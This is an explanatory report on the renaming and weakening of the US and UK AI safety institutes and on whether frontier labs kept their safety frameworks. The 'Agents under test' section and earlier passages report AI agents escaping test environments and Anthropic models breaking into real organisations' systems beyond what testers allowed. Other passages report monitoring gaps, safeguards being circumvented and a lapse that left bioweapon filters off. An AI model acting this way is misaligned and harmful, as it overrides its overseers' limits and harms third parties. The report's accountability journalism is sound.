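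Even the higher figure would only have authorised spending, because Congress decides each year how much of an authorised sum to provide. When the bill left committee, it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, and it will lapse if both have not passed it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would combine the centre's legal status with provisions overriding many state AI laws. Industry support for those provisions might help the centre's legal status pass, but many senators dislike them, which could cause the whole draft to fail.

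A law would stop a Commerce Secretary from abolishing the centre by announcement, but it would not guarantee a budget or a director. The White House pandemic office, for example, lost almost all its staff despite being established by law.

### "Super Intelligence" and the September pact

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

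The second renaming is almost no evidence of the government's attitude to the centre itself. The order applied to every department, and some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Trump said he liked the word "superintelligence" and thought it more accurate than "artificial". He does not seem to have meant that the safety programme would become much more ambitious, even though AI companies generally use the word for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

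The same day, Trump met technology executives at the White House and announced a voluntary safety pact. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among the attendees. The pact is separate from the executive order, and Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, describes it as a framework for self-regulation.

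Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after several reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. By early November his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their side of the pact. CAISSI would be the natural monitor, since its staff already test the companies' models, but it could hardly take on another large job with $10 million and no permanent head.

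### Closer to the White House

In *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, Carter (2026) reports that Trump put his director of national intelligence in charge of a new group that includes the vice-president and the Treasury secretary. A week later the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the official reason was that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

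The three officials were to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when the department fired one director and appointed another, so the White House probably gained influence over the centre well before it became CAISSI.

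An Associated Press investigation published on 8 November, and carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its safety reports on particular models had suddenly stopped. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Two former officials said the staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

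Critics said the White House might alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. An official who works near the national cyber director has a better chance of getting a dangerous model delayed than one who writes reports at NIST. But if the director decides not to delay it, the public may never learn that anyone warned about it.

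Some technical work still reaches the public through private companies. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale built it with the centre under an agreement from February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They answered about half correctly, and the best model answered about two-thirds correctly. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. This work is useful and shows that the centre still functions. But Scale published the results, and a company that wants more government contracts is not a substitute for a public body that reports what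 it finds.

### Britain drops "safety" as well

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Its original mandate covered dangerous capabilities, loss of control over AI, and harms to society such as biased output.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The timing, three days after Vance's speech at the Paris summit, made it look as though Britain wanted to please Washington. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) gave other reasons, writing that the new name better reflected the serious risks the institute worked on and what the public expected of such a body.

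The remit no longer covered bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle said other programmes in his department dealt with. He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The remit still included harm that could come from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them, though the word "security" might have seemed to rule this out. Kyle wrote that the government could not ignore this possibility.

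The AI Security Institute (AISI) published more after it was renamed than before. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025, was its first public analysis of two years of test results. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and found that they had overtaken experts with doctorates in parts of chemistry and biology. The testers had found ways round every model's safeguards, though this was taking them much longer than it used to. The models were also getting better at the skills they would need to evade human control.

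In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released parts of its testing software for others to use, along with a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. That test has little to do with national security, so the new name does not seem to have restricted the institute's research much.

Britain's institute has changed directors too. Oliver Ilott ran it at first, and Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, later served as interim director. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI, was director by September 2026. The technical team stayed large through these changes. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it had over a hundred experts, and the AI Security Institute describes itself as the largest government team in its field.

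The Associated Press estimated that CAISSI's $10 million was about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which would make the British figure roughly $80 million. On 24 October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. How much that raises the annual budget depends on how many years it covers. A month later the government announced another £500 million in the Budget for AI testing and cyber defence, but much of that is for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it can't all be counted as AISI's.

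AISI has been less attentive to Parliament. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet its staff for an inquiry into AI and work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members would be away. This may have been only poor scheduling, but Parliament is one of the few bodies that can ask AISI awkward questions on the public's behalf.

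### Shut out for a month

Anthropic gave AISI its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not give it Mythos 5.1 before launching that model on 1 September. The journalist Ross Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without AISI testing it beforehand. Similar American organisations did get access. According to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, British officials feared that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier models.

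The reason became clearer later that month, when it emerged that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Sean Cairncross, who ran the office, was also helping to manage the American centre. An official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes the official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". In June the United States had also temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which in effect barred foreigners from using them.

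Narayan lobbied against the request, and on 12 October he announced that AISI would keep its early access. When reporters asked whether this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan recounts.

In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled the factory inspectorate that Britain founded in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills, to show that laws achieve little unless the state has people capable of enforcing them. AISI has a hundred experts but lacks the legal right of access that the inspectors had. It can examine a model only if the developer lets it, and now only if the American government does not object. ControlAI, a British campaign group, notes that the British government has promised to put AISI on a statutory footing,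 and wants it to become a regulator that licenses frontier developers. A British law would give AISI more power over companies that sell in Britain, though it might still have trouble getting a model that the American government had forbidden them to export.

### The letter of 29 November

AISI's most prominent warning so far is a four-page letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of models improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global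 action* (2026) also quotes them as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter the next day, and cited it before a committee of senior MPs. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree on human control of AI when Britain led the group in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and that Britain was offering its expertise to other countries.

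The letter is good evidence that the change of name did not stop AISI from studying loss of control. Its staff noticed a trend, judged what it meant and told the head of government, who responded within a day. But this was an easy test of AISI's independence, because Burnham was looking for support for an international agreement and the letter helped him make the case. He was also hearing about the danger from the industry, having spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. A harder test would be a finding that embarrassed the government, for example that a model it had bought for the health service was unsafe.

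### Before and after

| Measure | United States before June 2025 | United States since then | Britain before February 2025 | Britain since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Broad work on AI safety, including national security | "Demonstrable" security risks, foreign models, support for American industry | Dangerous capabilities, loss of control, harms to society | Serious security risks and crime added; loss of control kept; bias and free speech dropped |
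| Budget | Up to $10 million a year | Up to $10 million a year | £100 million to start the taskforce it grew from | Roughly $80 million a year, with £120 million more announced |
| Staff and leadership | One director for a year | Two directors gone in 2026, acting head since July | Technical team built up from 2023 | Several directors; over a hundred technical experts |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Google, Microsoft and xAI added | Voluntary, before release | Voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 at Washington's request |
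| Publication | Results of joint tests with Britain | Continued in 2025, halted by August 2026 | Results for individual models | Wider, including trend analysis and the letter |
| Independence | Inside the Commerce Department | Same department, with informal reporting to the White House | Inside a ministry | Inside a ministry |

In the United States, the institute's access to frontier models improved, while its publication, leadership and independence got worse. The government probably knows more about these models than it did in 2024, but the public learns less of what the government knows.

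### Institutes elsewhere

Most other governments kept the word "safety". Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, inside an agency that promotes information technology, and it has mainly produced guidance on how to evaluate and red-team models. Canada founded one that November with C$50 million over five years. It shares the initials CAISI with the US centre, which has caused some confusion. South Korea opened an institute the same month at a government research centre for electronics. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis that neither the UK's AISI nor the US CAISI has.

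India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. The Indian government's early safety projects dealt with subjects such as deepfakes and bias. Britain dropped bias from AISI's remit a few weeks after India's announcement. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, well after Britain and the United States had stopped using that name, and AISI has since agreed to work closely with the Australian institute.

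The EU AI Office, set up within the European Commission in 2024, does some of the same work as the safety institutes, but it is also a regulator that can enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It has more legal authority than any of the institutes that had "safety" in their names, though its own name never included the word.

All of these bodies except India's and Australia's joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. India's was not among the ten founding members, and Australia's did not yet exist, though the Australian government took part. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name omits both "safety" and "institutes", which makes it easier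 for the United States to remain a member.

### Did the new names matter?

People who see the renamings as a loss of vigilance can point to real losses. When Britain renamed its institute, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope. In the United States, Lutnick attacked regulation while giving the centre a mandate to help the companies it was testing, and the centre later fell silent.

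The dates do not fit this explanation very well. CAISI kept testing and publishing after June 2025, and the trouble over its directors began ten months later. Its reports had stopped appearing before Trump's order led to another renaming. Most of the deterioration came in 2026, after Anthropic had built a model good enough at hacking to alarm governments. The administration restricts the export of a model and insists on testing it before an ally does, so it is paying attention to AI risk, though it prefers to do so in private and for national advantage as well as safety.

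The new names may have protected the institutes. Trump revoked Biden's AI order but kept the testing team that had come out of the same policy, and a centre for "standards and innovation" is easier to defend to colleagues who think AI safety is a pretext for censorship. In Britain, the Treasury announced AISI's £120 million as part of a security package, alongside money for biosecurity and cyber defence. But nobody can know what would have happened to either institute under its old name. Justifying the work by national security also gives officials more reasons to keep the results secret, which may partly explain CAISI's silence.

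A third view is that a small institute does better work on fewer subjects. This fits Britain, where AISI dropped bias and free speech, kept the most severe risks and produced more work. It fits the United States less well, because Lutnick narrowed the list of risks but added commercial and diplomatic duties. Even in Britain, the narrower focus may make the institute harder to justify to the public in a decade without major AI incidents, because many people have experienced unfair decisions by computers but few will see the rare catastrophes it studies.

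Within four months of each other, both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names and shifted their focus towards national security, but the two then developed differently. A change of name is therefore a poor predictor of what happens to an institute. Continuity of leadership, money and the right to publish are better predictors, and AISI has had more of all three.

We cannot tell from two cases why the British and American institutes diverged after they were renamed. Britain was spending far more than the United States before either renaming, so the new names did not cause the gap between their budgets. In the United States, a president who distrusted the institute's purpose had replaced the one who founded it, whereas in Britain Burnham took over in July 2026 from a prime minister of his own party. Most of the leading AI companies are American, which gives Washington a reason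 to promote them and guard their models. Britain has to persuade foreign companies to give it access, so it needs a good reputation more. Any of these differences could explain the outcome. Comparisons with countries that kept the old name do not settle the question, because their institutes are smaller and test fewer unreleased models.

It is also possible that CAISI's staff are doing excellent work that they are not allowed to publish. People outside the government can't easily find out. Members of Congress, who have to decide whether the centre should get $20 million a year or $100 million, have been asking about this since August.

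## Have AI companies kept to their own safety commitments?

Much of the protection against frontier AI depends on rules that companies write for themselves, because government institutes can test only the models companies give them. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will need once a model reaches one.

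These promises are fairly easy to keep until a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The company must then hold back a product it wants to sell or break the promise, unless it has already rewritten the promise. All three companies have rewritten their frameworks, and Anthropic had done so eight times by July 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whether or not its rivals did the same. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

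Anthropic said it gave up the promise because one company's restraint might make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, so nothing had forced it to drop the promise.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy loosened the policy's most important commitment. But Anthropic had always warned that it might change its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so the promise was never as firm as many people believed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counts many abandoned commitments and treats the revision as a breach of trust. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, takes a milder view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing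 that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can largely automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its risks are contained, and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

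In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, on which it grades itself. GovAI thought both valuable, though the documents still rely largely on what the company chooses to report.

Most of the other revisions were smaller. Anthropic lists them in the policy's changelog and in dated notes on its website, usually with a reason.

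| Revision | Before | After | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after three months of improvements to a model | Full tests after six months | Teams were favouring frequent tests over good ones | Loosened |
| October 2024 | Stronger safeguards once a model can survive and copy itself without help | More tests and faster preparation at that point | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify the safeguards | Loosened |
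| October 2024 | No threshold for speeding up AI research | A threshold for it | Rapid progress could outrun the company's ability to assess risks | Tightened |
| March 2025 | Define the next safety level's tests by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider every threshold whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups | Loosened |
| May 2025 | Security standard leaves out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger | Loosened |
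| April 2026 | AI research threshold open to two readings | Threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear | Mostly clarified |
| April 2026 | Company decides when to seek outside review | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand one, and approves the reviewers | None in the changelog | Tightened |
| July 2026 | Unclear whether AI research threshold applies if overall progress is steady | It does not apply | The threshold is meant for runaway self-improvement | Narrowed |
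| July 2026 | All staff with ordinary clearance see the full Risk Report | At least 200 staff see it, and the rest see a lightly redacted version | Some details had become too sensitive as the company grew | Loosened |

Several of these reasons are sensible. A tired team running the same tests every three months might well learn less than one that had time to improve them. But the change also followed a missed deadline. In its notes from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company reported these lapses voluntarily and judged that they had posed minimal risk.

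The timing of the May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. The argument about theft may be correct, but the company could have made it a year earlier.

### OpenAI and the medium-risk limit

Under the trial framework it published in 2023, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, before and after safeguards. It would release only models graded medium or lower after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version, the company would consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

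Some of this apparent retreat is a change in terminology. In the new version, "high" describes a model's capability before safeguards are added, so the same model might have been graded "medium" under the old rules once OpenAI had added them. But the new framework has no fixed ceiling, and OpenAI can release such a model when it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's reason, given in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), was that as models became more capable, safety would increasingly depend on having the right safeguards in the real world.

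OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions help, but the clause still loosened the framework, because OpenAI can now cite a careless competitor as a reason to weaken its safeguards.

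OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers. It now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In 2023 OpenAI had defined the critical level of persuasion as the power to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In 2025 it argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it could deal with the problem through its terms of service, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unconvincing. He accepted that society also had to respond to the problem, but did not think this excused OpenAI.

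Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed another change that was missing from the company's list. The 2023 framework had required testing versions of a model that had been trained further for a dangerous task. The new framework required this testing only if OpenAI planned to release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

The revision was stricter in one respect. It gave more attention to models that might misbehave inside the company before release, which the old version had covered in a single sentence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis posted soon afterwards, praised this change but concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

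That vagueness led to a dispute in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI itself treated as high in cybersecurity. The group thought the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment during internal use. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The wording allowed both readings, which is a serious fault in a safety rule. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how it meets new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the worst risks.

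### Google DeepMind

In its first framework, DeepMind aimed to test its models each time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training. In the February 2025 version, it said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". This loosened the commitment, because "regularly" sets no deadline that an outsider could check. DeepMind's announcement of the new version was mainly about additions, including a plan for detecting models that deceive their developers.

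DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other leading developers adopted such safeguards. It argued that some safeguards do little for society unless all the leading developers adopt them. By early 2026, all three companies had said in writing that they might do less if their rivals did less. Each clause is reasonable alone, but together they mean that one developer's weak safeguards could release the other two from part of their commitments.

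DeepMind's September 2025 revision mostly tightened its framework. The company added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, because such a model might do harm before anyone outside the company could use it.

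Google's record on publishing results is weaker. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without the safety documentation that usually accompanies a new model, and published the documentation some weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul summit commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and had described the early release as experimental. If companies can postpone their safety reports by calling a widely available product an experiment, the promise to publish them does not mean much.

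### Safety teams and their computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI expected to buy far more, so the pledge would probably amount to much less than 20 per cent of its later total.

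OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, until its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that it had never received the 20 per cent of computing power it was promised and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

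In October 2024, OpenAI closed another team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for very advanced AI. A Mission Alignment team, set up in September 2024, lasted until February 2026. OpenAI described its closure as a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader its chief futurist.

Closing a team does not necessarily end its work, and researchers spread across a company may influence its products more than a separate group would. But outsiders could at least ask whether the Superalignment team had received the computing power it was promised, which is harder to do for safety work with no budget of its own. Three closures in under two years also suggest that OpenAI's managers did not regard these teams as permanent, although an institution that had to keep watch for decades presumably would.

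### Agents under test

In July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. The outside partner that built the tests had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

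Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests. The search missed a set of records, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. These contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company might never have found it if it had not agreed to show its records to someone else. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe. It notified everyone affected.

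Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs by Britain's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did in such tests, but no longer does so by default.

Anthropic was slower to settle on what the incidents meant. It told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence that the models had misaligned goals, but later retreated from this. The misconfiguration explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it then broke into systems there. Vaughan found that NASA had explained damaged O-rings in much the same way, with a local cause for each case.

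In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had chosen the higher rating to reflect uncertainty. That was a cautious choice for a company about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI published a report on its agents' escape and has disclosed two more.

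### The filters that were off

Anthropic's August report also disclosed the clearest case of a company failing to do what it had promised. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging.

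Under its policy, Anthropic could relax the filters for people it trusted if it controlled their access and monitored them. Here outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many without adequate checks, and nobody was monitoring them. When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse, so the lapse probably did little harm. But the risk assessment it published in February 2026 had not considered these platforms. Anthropic has since corrected that assessment and now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

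Anthropic published all this itself, and Mowshowitz credits it for doing so in *Anthropic Risk Report*. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This makes it hard to rank the companies, because one that looks for its failures and reports them will appear worse than one that does neither.

### What METR found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

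The reviewers found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the review relatively lightweight because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but did not remove anything from it.

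An agreement based on the models' limited abilities will not last. Under Anthropic's policy, a company can rely heavily on those limits when the danger first becomes plausible, but is expected to need other evidence as its models improve. The models are improving quickly, and METR did not think the other evidence was good enough yet. In its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR had also relied on temporary reassurance, drawing some of its confidence from the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident (METR, 2026).

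Anthropic also asked Claude to compare a draft of the August report with internal messages and documents. In its review, which Anthropic published, Claude called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair, but released the report without addressing it in more detail.

METR has been more critical of what Anthropic wrote about AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.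 Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July, a week before the date its report covered.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This counts in the company's favour, because it would not have met the threshold four months after rewriting it if the rewrite had been purely for convenience.

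Outsiders still see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement. METR's own access has improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that since October six METR staff have been able to use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

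Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all voluntarily took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 put pressure on both of his former employers. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also took the possibility of extinction seriously but judged current models to be low-risk. He and Coxon disagreed less about the danger than about whether it was responsible to keep working on AI at Anthropic.

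David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and had called its culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, published by Digital Market Reports, includes OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson was in a good position to know how OpenAI turned test results into public assurances. The company's reply is hard to check because companies rarely announce when they have slowed a release.

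Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a similar charge in more detail that month. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, had listed actions that seemed to contradict the company's talk of caution, including the February rewrite of its policy and the letter to Congress. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better, but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He then listed decisions that had lost the company money or political support, such as backing California's SB 53, blocking more biological questions than its rivals did, and delaying the release of Mythos. Such decisions are better evidence than statements of concern, but the company made each one separately and could decide differently next time.

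### Anthropic delays a model

The strongest recent evidence of caution came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

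Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. That makes the delay more impressive, since organisations usually slow down only after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's policy required a delay only if the company had a clear lead or all its close rivals had strong safeguards, and neither was obviously true.

Anthropic's six-week training delay may have little practical effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped, so delaying one model by six weeks delays the field by much less. The delay might matter more as a precedent, if it makes another one easier to propose inside Anthropic or persuades a rival to do the same.

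### Learning or erosion?

A company that never changed its framework would soon be running useless tests, so the number of revisions doesn't show whether a company has kept its commitments. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at the timing and direction of each change. Examining one revision closely can make their idea more precise, and a good candidate is Anthropic's May 2026 change to its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

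Anthropic's old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier. A model reaches the new threshold only if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Anthropic said the change would "better track the threat model of concern".

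Anthropic probably moved the threshold after a model had come close to it, and that timing is the most telling sign of whether it kept to its commitment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that its models might provide significant help to the relevant people but did not meet the new threshold. Those models might have crossed the old threshold on an ordinary reading of its wording. In November the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the new threshold either.

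An outsider can also ask what the company learned that led it to change a commitment. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests in 2024, it explained what had gone wrong with the shorter one. When it changed the weapons threshold, it gave only a short explanation in the changelog and cited no experiment, incident or expert objection. "Significantly help" is vague, since a good textbook might qualify, and a more precise threshold is easier to apply, but Anthropic could have made the wording more precise without raising the threshold.

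Moving the higher threshold seems to have weakened Anthropic's safeguards only modestly. The company already filters biological questions under a lower threshold, which covers known weapons, and it promises to keep those protections. The move postponed the extra work Anthropic will do if a model crosses the higher threshold: extending the protections to more kinds of use, identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon, and sharing its findings with policymakers.

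Anthropic does best on openness. It published the revision with the changes marked, recorded it in its changelog, and listed the new threshold near the front of its *Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI was less open, saying nothing about tests of further-trained models. Publishing a change lets other people debate it, though it does not make the change a good one.

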